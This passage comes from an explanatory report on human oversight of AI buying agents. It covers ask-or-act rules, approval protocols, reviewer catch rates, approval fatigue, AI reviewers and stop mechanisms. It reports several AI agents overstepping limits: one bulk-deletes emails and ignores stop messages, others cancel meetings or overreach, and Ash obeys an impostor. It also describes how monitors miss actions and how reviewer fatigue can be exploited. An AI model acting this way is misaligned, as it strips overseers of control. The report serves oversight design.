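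The formula leaves out the chance that the person wrongly rejects a good deal. If the manager does this 5% of the time, and a good deal is worth $200 more than the next best option, each question costs another $9.80 on average. The break-even loss then rises to about $1,770.

The inputs are also uncertain. If the agent's true error rate is 0.5% instead of 2%, a question about a possible $3,000 loss saves only $10.50 on average and isn't worth asking. The office can estimate the rate by checking a sample of past orders, which is safer than relying on the agent's stated confidence. The 70% catch rate is an assumption, and it will be too high if a busy manager approves requests without reading them.

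An agent can make small questions worth asking by grouping them. Ten unrelated decisions that each risk $500 would not justify ten interruptions, but a single list of all ten would save an expected $70. This works if the manager can check the list in little more time than one decision takes, and if none of the decisions is urgent.

### Checking for missing information before bargaining

Zhao and Li (2025), in *GAIA*, propose a fuller set of rules for agents that negotiate for businesses. Their agent first asks one question chosen to reveal as much as possible, such as whether volume, delivery time or payment terms most affect the supplier's price. It then gathers facts in a screening phase and may start bargaining only when it has enough of them. Zhao and Li measure this with a *task-completeness index*:

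index = required facts known / required facts in total.

By default, an agent can bargain once it knows a 0.7 share of the required facts, and it is ready to commit at 0.85. Suppose the office requires seven facts: the model, the stock, the delivery date, the delivery charge, the warranty, the returns policy and the payment terms. An agent that knows four of them is at 0.57 and must keep asking. With five it reaches 0.71 and can bargain, and with six it reaches 0.86, which is enough to commit.

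The missing fact could be the delivery date, which this office needs. Zhao and Li offer a weighted version of the index for such cases. If the date has a weight of 1 and each of the other facts has a weight of 0.3, knowing everything except the date gives 1.8/2.8 = 0.64, and the agent cannot even start bargaining. The index also never falls, because the design assumes the agent never loses a fact it has learned. But a fact can go out of date. If the supplier moves delivery from 26 February to 5 March, the software should reopen that item.

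Before any message goes out, another check looks for binding language and terms beyond the agent's authority. It rewrites phrases like "we commit to" in tentative language and marks the message as needing approval. An offer beyond the agent's authority also needs approval. The agent must ask a person if it nears or crosses a limit, if two or three rounds bring no new information, if the other side becomes hostile, or if it suspects manipulation.

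Read literally, the rule on limits would interrupt the manager too often. In one of Zhao and Li's examples, the agent may discuss prices of $50,000 to $60,000 and must escalate when the supplier asks for $62,000. Under that rule, the office's agent would have to escalate after the chair supplier's first reply, because the opening price of $180 is above the office's $150 ceiling. A better rule would apply the limit only to prices the agent is about to accept or offer, and let it answer high opening prices by itself.

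The proposal is more useful on what to show the person. The request includes the last few messages, the known and missing facts, the limit at risk and the options with their drawbacks. For the chairs, it might read:

> The supplier offers 40 chairs at $145, with delivery on 26 February. I may accept up to $140 without your approval. I still don't know the returns policy. You could (A) approve $145, (B) have me offer $140 again and risk losing the delivery slot, or (C) change the order. Which do you prefer?

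Option C gives the manager a reason to think about the basement.

Zhao and Li call GAIA a conceptual blueprint and leave empirical testing to future work. They illustrate it with invented conversations and suggest experiments, such as comparing gates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 or switching off the check on outgoing messages. The defaults are therefore starting points that have not yet been tested to see whether they prevent bad deals or whether people can keep up with the questions.

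### When nobody answers

An agent that must ask a person before acting also needs a rule for what to do when that person is unavailable, such as during a meeting. Scerri and colleagues learned this from *Electric Elves*, a system of agents that helped a research group at the University of Southern California with its daily work. Each researcher had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk.

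In an early version, Friday learned from its user's past choices when to ask and when to act. After asking, it waited indefinitely, while the other researchers sat in the meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming. The team then had Friday act by itself if the user did not reply within five minutes. This helped, but when the system ran around the clock, one agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a timeout. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

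Reply times help explain why five minutes was a poor choice. Scerri and colleagues report that users took five minutes on average to answer at their workstations but an hour on a handheld device. If the chance of a reply is the same in every minute, as their model assumes, 63% of users at workstations will answer within five minutes, but only 8% of those on handheld devices will. The agent will decide the other 92% of handheld cases by itself.

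Scerri and colleagues replaced the single timeout with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps for reaching a decision. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the agent, and D changes the arrangements to gain time. The five-minute rule is H(5)A. With HDA, the agent asks the user, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and decides alone only if the user still hasn't replied.

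The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, how likely an answer is at each moment, and how much waiting costs. For a strategy that asks a person until time *T* and then lets the agent decide, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) · (*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)) d*t* + (chance of no answer by *T*) · (*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)).

Here *P*(*t*) describes how likely the person is to answer at time *t*, *W*(*t*) is the cost of waiting until then, and *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions.

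When the chance of a reply is the same each minute, the agent should keep waiting as long as another minute costs less than it is worth. Suppose the manager's decision is worth $60 more than the agent's. If replies take an hour on average, another minute of waiting has a one-in-60 chance of producing one, so it is worth $1. If the manager is at a desk and replies take five minutes on average, each minute is worth $12. If the cost per minute never rises, the agent has no reason to take the decision back once it has started to wait.

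The chair supplier's offer might stay open until 5 p.m. on Friday. Waiting does almost no harm until then, but afterwards the deal is gone. The agent should therefore wait until shortly before five instead of using a short timeout. It can also ask the supplier to keep the offer open until Monday, which is the D step. According to Scerri and colleagues, gaining time is most valuable when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low. A manager at a desk will probably answer anyway, and one on a long flight won't answer even with an extra hour. Asking for more time also has a drawback in a negotiation, because the supplier may guess that the agent needs someone's approval.

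The revised Friday planned its steps in advance and could delay a meeting at most three times. Users could also set firm rules, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime or never acting alone in the five minutes before a meeting. Ten researchers used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, the agents made at least half of the delays. People and agents therefore shared the work, but these figures don't measure how many of the agents' decisions were right.

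### Choosing a default

After the last step in the strategy, the agent can accept the deal, refuse it or keep holding. The best choice depends on the deal:

| Decision | If nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| book the goods lift, with free cancellation | accept | anyone can undo it later |
| pay $80 more for Tuesday, when Thursday costs nothing extra | refuse | the office loses little |
| buy 40 chairs at $145, offer open until Friday | hold until Friday, then refuse | waiting is cheap, and the agent may not accept $145 alone |
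| buy the last 40 chairs that can arrive in time, at $139 | accept | the price is within the agent's authority, and refusing leaves new staff without chairs |
| buy the same chairs at $145 | ask a deputy, then refuse | silence does not give the agent more authority |

For deals that the agent has authority to accept, the office can compare the expected loss from accepting, *p* · *L*, with the expected loss from refusing, (1 − *p*) · *G*, where *G* is how much more a good deal would be worth than the next best option. With *p* at 2% and *L* at $3,000, accepting is better if *G* is more than about $61.

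But the deals that trigger a question are likely to be worse than average. If 20% of them are bad, a good deal has to be worth more than $750 to justify accepting without an answer. An office that used its overall error rate instead would accept too many of the flagged deals.

### Giving an agent a reason to ask

Fixed triggers catch only the cases that somebody thought of. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study whether an agent could learn when to ask. They leave the original agent unchanged and add a layer that decides whether to carry out its next action. At each step, this layer chooses to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*. At the same moment, a human chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. The two choices together determine what happens:

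| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | the action goes ahead | the action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | the action goes ahead | the human can keep it, replace it or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, the human can intervene only if the agent asks. They designed it this way to study why an agent would defer voluntarily, so the model does not cover a person who stops an agent without being asked.

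Their main guarantee is that if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the human does not lose. This depends on two assumptions. The first is that the interaction is a *Markov potential game*, in which a single shared quantity, the potential Φ, tracks each player's gain or loss from changing its own behaviour. Each player's total value is then Φ plus a term that depends only on the other player's behaviour. The second, the "ask-burden" assumption, is that the human's extra term never gets smaller when the agent asks less often. This rules out a human who benefits from simply being asked.

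The proof is short:

1. The agent switches from asking to playing, and its value does not fall.
2. The agent's extra term depends only on the human's behaviour, which has not changed. Φ therefore cannot have fallen.
3. The human's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in the human's extra term. Neither is negative, so the human is no worse off.

The guarantee compares playing with asking, and both can lead to a bad outcome. If the manager always trusts the buying agent, a $175 order goes through whether or not the agent asks, so the agent has no reason to interrupt the manager. The manager is no worse off than before, as the theorem requires, but the office still overpays.

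The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Whatever helps one then helps the other by definition, and the hard part is listing the unsafe actions. For this case, Overman and Bayati also prove that if the work can be shared safely at all, there is a safe way to share it with the least possible oversight, and neither side alone can reduce that oversight without giving up safety.

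A weaker guarantee holds when the two rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward can deviate from a shared one by up to *κ* per step, the human's loss from the agent's switch is at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor per step. With *κ* = 10 cents and *γ* = 0.99, the human could lose up to $40. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly in long tasks, and it would weaken further if the agent had a private reason to close deals.

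Overman and Bayati first tested the idea in a simple grid world, where they added lava to the original agent's usual route. The simulated human could recognise danger but did not know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent with a random safe move. After training, the agent reached the goal without touching lava and asked the human in about 28% of steps, down from around half at the start.

A more realistic test used 144 scenarios in which an assistant had unclear instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without a definite guest list. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one acting as the agent and the other as the human, trained on 114 scenarios and were tested on the other 30. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the agent asked 3.9% of the time and the simulated human oversaw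 2.7% of the time.

These results show that two models can learn to coordinate their questions and checks, but a purchasing manager may not behave like the second model, which trained with the first for many rounds and never got tired. The simulation also made every step safe when the agent asked and the human oversaw, which amounts to setting *q* to 100% in the ask-or-act rule.

### How software pauses an exchange

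A program that waits for a person has to save its place, deliver the question and recognise the answer. The two main standards for agents now have built-in ways to do this.

In A2A, the protocol for connecting agents from different firms, only a *task* can pause. A2A's *Life of a Task* explains that an agent may answer a request with a single message, which completes the interaction, or with a task that runs until it finishes or needs something. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes nine possible task states. Two of them are interruptions, "input required" and "authentication required". If the supplier's agent needs to know whether the office will take model B, the pause works like this:

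1. The supplier's agent changes the task's state to "input required" and attaches the question.
2. The office's software learns of the change. By default, its original call simply returns at this point. It can also check the task at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or have the supplier's system notify it.
3. The office's software gets an answer and sends it with the same task number.
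4. The supplier's agent continues from where it stopped.

If the task has already ended when the answer arrives, the protocol returns an error, so the manager's late approval cannot reinstate a cancelled order.

A2A does not determine who supplies the answer. AG2's *Advanced*, a guide to the framework's A2A features, describes such a pause from the office's side. When the remote agent needs input, AG2 runs a function the developer wrote and continues the same turn with the function's result. In the example, the function waits for someone to type a reply. A developer could instead have it ask another model, and the supplier's agent would receive the answer in the same form. An office that wants a person to decide has to build that into the function.

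The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools such as databases and ordering systems. A tool that needed a person's approval used to send its question over an open connection, and many systems kept the paused work in one server's memory. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) explains how this failed in large installations. Network equipment could close an idle connection while the person was still reading, or a routine update could shut down the server that held the paused work.

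The July 2026 version of MCP replaced this with *multi round-trip requests*, in which the tool ends its reply instead of waiting. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) makes the new method compulsory for servers that need to ask the user something. If the office's purchasing system worked this way, an order above the approval threshold would go through these steps:

1. The buying agent calls the purchasing tool to order 40 chairs for $5,800.
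2. The tool replies that it needs input. It includes a form for the manager and a sealed record of where it stopped, and then closes the request.
3. The office's software shows the form to the manager, however long that takes.
4. The software repeats the original call, adding the manager's answer and the sealed record.
5. The tool checks the record and places or refuses the order.

Any server with the right key can handle the last step, so nothing is lost if the first server has shut down. Caldeira built a demonstration in which an agent asks permission to delete database tables. The demonstration ran on one server, so it shows the pause and the repeated call but not a switch between servers.

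Caldeira recommends signing the sealed record and including the details of the action in it, so that an agent cannot get approval for 40 chairs and then repeat the call with 400. The record should also expire, and the tool should refuse the action if anything does not match. The record lasts five minutes in the demonstration, which would be too short for a manager who usually takes an hour to answer. A longer period leaves more time for the price or stock to change, so the purchasing tool should check both again before placing the order. Caldeira also advises limiting how many times one tool call can ask for input, because a faulty tool could otherwise ask a person to confirm the same thing forever.

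The signature on the record protects the tool's own data but not the manager's answer, which comes from the office's software. If the buying agent controls that software, the agent could fill in "approved" itself. The form should therefore go to the manager through a channel the agent cannot write to, such as the trusted screen that AP2 uses for mandates, and the tool should accept only an answer signed by the manager.

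## How well people and AI supervisors catch bad decisions

A signed approval proves that the purchasing manager approved an order, but not that the manager read it. Approval thresholds, mandates and pauses all depend on a reviewer who notices when something is wrong. Researchers have recently tested human and AI reviewers on decisions already known to be bad, and both let many of them through.

### What Project Deal's participants noticed

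Project Deal lets us compare people's opinions of their agents' deals with what a better agent would have achieved. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel in December 2025, with the same 69 people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges, and it produced the 186 deals.

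For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more than Haiku agents when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, each about a fifth of the $12 median price. Opus agents also closed about two more deals per person.

After the market closed, participants judged the results of all four runs without knowing what distinguished them. The two models received nearly equal fairness ratings (4.05 and 4.06), but 1 meant unfair to one side and 7 unfair to the other, so bad deals in opposite directions would cancel out. Participants' rankings of the runs are more direct evidence. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

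No participant had the opportunity to approve a deal, so the experiment cannot show how many bad ones an approval step would have stopped. But the reviewer would have needed different information to catch each kind of error:

| Error | Would the owner probably catch it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| buying a snowboard identical to the owner's | yes | the owner knows what is at home |
| inventing a house move during the talks | only if the request includes the messages | the final terms look normal |
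| selling a broken bike for $38 when a better agent got $65 | probably not | the owner never sees the other price |
| missing a deal that a better agent would have made | no | no request reaches the owner |

The office's manager would also probably remember the 15 chairs in the basement, but would have no way of knowing that another agent could have got them for $136 instead of $145. To catch a poor price, the manager would need something to compare it with, such as the last three orders or a quote from another supplier.

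### A simulated day with an overeager assistant

In a more controlled test, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a scripted day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

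Each participant used one of three permission systems. Some approved or denied each action. Others saw only the ten actions a model had flagged for review. The rest first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Rules set in advance |
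|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules were the least protected. The gap between them and the people who approved every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap between them and the model-screened group did not. The assistant completed most of the necessary actions under all three systems.

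The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which only postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when prompted. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Some of these approvals contradicted what participants had said before the simulated day, when they were asked what the assistant should do in several sample cases. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later received a prompt about the same kind of overreach, and they approved it in 24.

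Yan cannot say why this group approved more. Part of the reason may be that people who chose "never" for a category received no prompts about it, which left the more permissive participants to answer. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the 39.6% blocking rate includes everything the "never" rules stopped.

The model's screening flagged all seven overreach actions in this small test, but people then approved nearly half of them. Some may have wanted the extra help. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as overreach, and at least 84% of people in every group allowed it. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake. Even so, an office should expect a manager to approve some unrequested extras, such as an extended warranty on the chairs, just because the agent presents them as part of the job.

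Participants reported feeling in control under all three systems, so a manager's confidence in an approval process is poor evidence that it works.

### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop examining requests after seeing many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate is not a fault in itself. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them a request they should refuse.

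In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 sessions (13.6%), while the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

People refused only six commands that the automated check would have allowed. If either one could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the check alone.

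Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Because the refusal rate was very low from the start, fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Most testers were not examining the prompts closely even early on.

The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing a feature it sells. The testers also read commands in technical language, while a purchasing manager would see a price and a quantity. Still, the result is a reason not to assume a high catch rate. In the ask-or-act rule, the manager had a 70% chance of catching a bad commitment. If that chance were 13.6%, a $15 question would pay for itself only if a mistake could cost about $5,500, nearly the price of the whole chair order.

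People examine some requests more closely than others. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. But a plan is also easier to judge than a single command, which may mean little without the steps around it.

Many users stop answering prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

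Software should therefore be careful about learning from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving. If the manager approves 20 delivery surcharges in a row, the office's software should not treat this as a sign that the manager wants the next one approved automatically.

### What the request shows

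A reviewer can also fail because the request leaves out information they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless on their own but complete something the user had forbidden. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

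The chair order could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the manager has capped the total at $5,800, and the supplier then adds $2 a chair for Tuesday delivery. A request to "confirm Tuesday delivery with the approved supplier" looks like a scheduling matter, but approving it would raise the total to $5,880.

Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of approval screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

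| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| the same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

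Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain. After adjustment, people approved an estimated 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the statement than with the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The statement made no difference when the problem depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

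These volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because half of what they saw was unsafe. A manager who receives one bad request a month has less reason to be suspicious. Still, the office can easily copy the better screens. Its software could replace the question about Tuesday with this message: "You set a limit of $5,800 including delivery. Confirming Tuesday brings the total to $5,880."

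### An AI manager with the same blind spots

If human reviewers tire, an office might have another AI approve its agent's decisions. Anthropic tried this in the second phase of Project Vend. The shopkeeper agent, Claudius, had been giving too many discounts and free items, so Anthropic added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, and required Claudius to report to it.

Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Cash, the shop's manager, also refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though both meant losing all the revenue from the sale. Anthropic suspects the shop began to make money despite Cash's management.

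Cash approved eight requests for every one it refused, a rate of about 89%. This is lower than the 97% among users of Claude Code, and some of the customers may have deserved a refund, so the ratio does not prove that Cash was a poor judge. One mistake is better evidence. An employee asked Claudius to consider a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts.

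Anthropic links the two agents' shared blind spots to their use of the same model. Procedures helped the shop more than the manager did. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. Similarly, a required check of the furniture inventory would catch the 15 chairs in the basement more reliably than a second agent with the same incomplete information.

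A model can be even more lenient when it reviews its own work within the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of actions. The models tended to rate an action higher when it appeared as their own earlier output than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve code containing a security risk that somebody had tricked it into adding.

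Telling the model that it had written the code did not produce the bias. The bias came from the structure of the conversation, and more reasoning did not reliably remove it. It was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself, so tests that use prepared examples can make a self-reviewing agent look safer than it will be in use. If the office wants a model to review the chair order, its software should present the order in a new conversation instead of asking the buying agent to review it.

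A new conversation removes only this source of leniency. Cash and Claudius were separate agents, and both still missed the problem with the onions.

### Reviewers built on a different model

A different model might miss different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors among them. The reviewers were Claude itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models from Google.

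Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by an outside model found 56.7%. Mixing the models caught about a third more errors with the same number of reviews, but still missed over 40%.

The outside model's ability may explain much of the gain. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so Song could not separate the benefit of using a different model from that of using a good one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap outside reviewer, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. An office that uses a weak model as its second reviewer to save money may gain very little.

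The evidence also has weaknesses. Song had no raw output for Claude's reviews and excluded one set of doubtful origin. In the remaining data, Claude reviewed its own work only slightly better in a new session than in the one where it had written it, a smaller effect than Khullar and colleagues' results might suggest. The experiment included no reviews of negotiations, and all four models are less advanced than current ones.

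An AI reviewer from the same developer as the agent can also do well if it has a narrow job and the right evidence. The automated check in Claude Code, for example, runs on a Claude model. According to Anthropic, it receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot influence its decision with them. The results of the agent's tools are also withheld, because a web page or document might contain hostile instructions.

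In an early test, this check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, the office's manager might say "sort out the delivery", and a reviewer might accept this as consent to a $400 surcharge.

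Handoffs make consent harder to judge, because a receiving agent sees the previous agent's instruction as if it came from the user. Anthropic therefore runs the check when an agent hands work to a subagent and again when the result comes back. In the chair order, the check would be most likely to stop "delivery at any price" at the handoff, when it could still compare the instruction with the manager's request. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person. If nobody is available, it ends the process.

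### Fewer approvals or more

The main reason to have a person review every action is that when a filter chooses what the person sees, the person never sees the risky actions it misses. Several permitted steps can also add up to something forbidden, as in the invoice example. It is also hard to predict which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions by a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45.

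The case for asking for fewer approvals is that each request uses some of the reviewer's attention. Turan simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, but whose catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the software sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it shows that more review can make a system less safe, but not how often this happens with real people.

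Under the same assumption, an attacker can exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In the simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The tired reviewer approved the malicious action 40% of the time when the software escalated 88% of routine actions, but still caught it when the software escalated 26%. A supplier's agent could try something similar by sending the manager dozens of trivial questions about packaging before slipping in a change to the returns policy.

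A simple comparison shows how good a filter has to be. Suppose it passes on a share *s* of the bad decisions, and the person catches a share *q*₁ of those. If the person would catch a share *q*₂ when reviewing everything, the filter is better when

*s* · *q*₁ > *q*₂.

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands when fresh and 5% after many prompts. At those rates, a fresh reviewer who saw only 29% of the dangerous commands would catch about as many as a tired reviewer who saw them all. A filter that kept the reviewer fresh would therefore catch more than showing them everything if it forwarded more than 29% of the dangerous commands. In Yan's study, the model forwarded all the overreach while cutting the prompts from 18 to 10.

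According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that agents should escalate only uncertain or higher-impact actions. Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a core weakness. These companies sell agents and benefit when customers interrupt those agents less, but the experiments support them on this point.

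It is better for software to check every action and for people to review a few complete decisions. The orchestrator can compare every price, quantity and date with the office's limits, which would tire a person. A model in a separate conversation can check the messages for promises and unrequested extras. The manager then sees one request for the whole order, alongside the original instructions, recent prices and the furniture inventory. The manager should be able to change the order, for example from 40 chairs to 25, as well as approve or refuse it. An office that places two orders a year can have a person review both, but one that places 200 a week needs a filter and should have someone check a random sample of what the filter lets through. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

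The reviewers need testing too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of agents erodes the skills people need to supervise them, and that developers should treat the needs of overseers as seriously as the abilities of agents. The office could occasionally insert a fake order with an obvious fault, such as delivery in April, and record whether the manager refuses it. It could then use a measured catch rate in its calculations instead of an assumed one.

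People who stop approving each step may still be watching the agent. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code from early 2026, experienced users let the agent run without approvals more often than new users, but they also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people should be in a position to step in when needed. Stepping in is easier with code, which a programmer can test before release, than with a purchase. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and a buying agent that worked as fast could accept a bad offer before a manager had opened the transcript.

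## How a person stops an exchange under way

A manager who opens the transcript in time still needs a reliable way to stop the exchange. Writing "stop" to the agent is the obvious method, but it failed in a widely reported case in February 2026.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. She asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's history and left out her instruction to wait for approval. The agent began deleting old emails in bulk.

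Yue sent the OpenClaw agent four messages from her phone in about three minutes, but it kept going. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and ended the program. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that hundreds of emails were lost, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them.

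OpenClaw had a stop command, but it halted the agent only if the whole message was `/stop` or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. The program treated any other message as ordinary text for the model. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change, added 14 phrases to the list. The release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) also list "do not do that" and stop words in other languages, including Spanish, Chinese and Arabic.

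| Time | Yue's message | On the old list? | On the new list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | a question about what the agent was doing | no | no |
| 6:01 | "Do not do that" | no | yes |
| 6:02 | "Stop don't do anything" | no | yes |
| 6:03 | "STOP OPENCLAW" | no | yes |

The code change matches Yue's wording, which suggests that her case prompted it, though it does not mention her. If her copy used the old list, "stop" alone would have halted the agent, but her more emphatic version could not have.

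A longer list of stop phrases helps, but someone in a panic may still type one that isn't on it. Looser matching would halt the buying agent by mistake. If any message containing "stop" halted it, so would "don't stop until you have a quote from both suppliers". A stop button, like the one in OpenClaw's web interface, avoids the problem because it has only one meaning.

### Ash and its owner

A message from an agent's owner can change its course immediately. In another of the tests by Shapira and colleagues, the agent Ash had published a document that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and rejected every remedy as too small. Ash deleted the names from its memory files, showed what it had removed, and finally agreed to leave the chat server. For more than an hour, it kept promising to go. Then its owner, Chris, wrote that the server was Ash's and that Ash should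 kick out anyone who wanted it to leave. Ash replied that it would stay.

The owner's message had this effect because the model gave it more weight than the researcher's demands. An impostor could exploit the same deference. When a researcher changed his display name to "Chris" in a channel Ash already knew, Ash noticed the different account number and refused to obey. But when he opened a new private channel under that name, Ash accepted him as its owner. It complied with a request to shut down, deleted the files holding its memory and instructions, and gave him administrative access.

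Yue failed to stop her agent despite having the authority to do so, and the impostor succeeded without it. Both relied on a model to read a message, judge who sent it and choose to comply. Two incidents don't give a failure rate, but they show that a model can fail to comply with an authorized person's message or comply with an impostor's.

A stop enforced outside the agent doesn't depend on the model's judgment, because the surrounding software stops calling the model or refuses to carry out its requests. OpenClaw's `/stop` works this way even though the user types it into a chat, because the program acts on it directly. *Sub agents*, from the hosting company Cloudflare, describes a similar command for developers that ends a running sub-agent at once and keeps its stored data. But the sub-agent starts again the next time another program calls it, so a developer who wants it to stay off also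 has to prevent further calls.

Telling the agent to stop is still useful after the software has blocked its actions. The office's buying agent could then list its open offers and unfinished bookings for a person or program to check against the records.

### Pausing, replacing, cancelling and shutting down

Suppose the purchasing manager remembers the 15 chairs in the basement while the agents are still bargaining over 40. The manager could intervene in four ways:

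| Intervention | What it does to the chair order | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| pause | holds all outgoing messages while someone counts the chairs | nothing for now, but the agents keep their history and can resume |
| replace one decision | changes the quantity from 40 to 25 | the negotiation |
| cancel | ends this order | the agents' work on other orders |
| shut down an agent | switches off the buying agent | only work that does not need that agent |

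Chris replaced one of Ash's decisions and left the agent running. Yue shut her agent down because she had no gentler method that worked.

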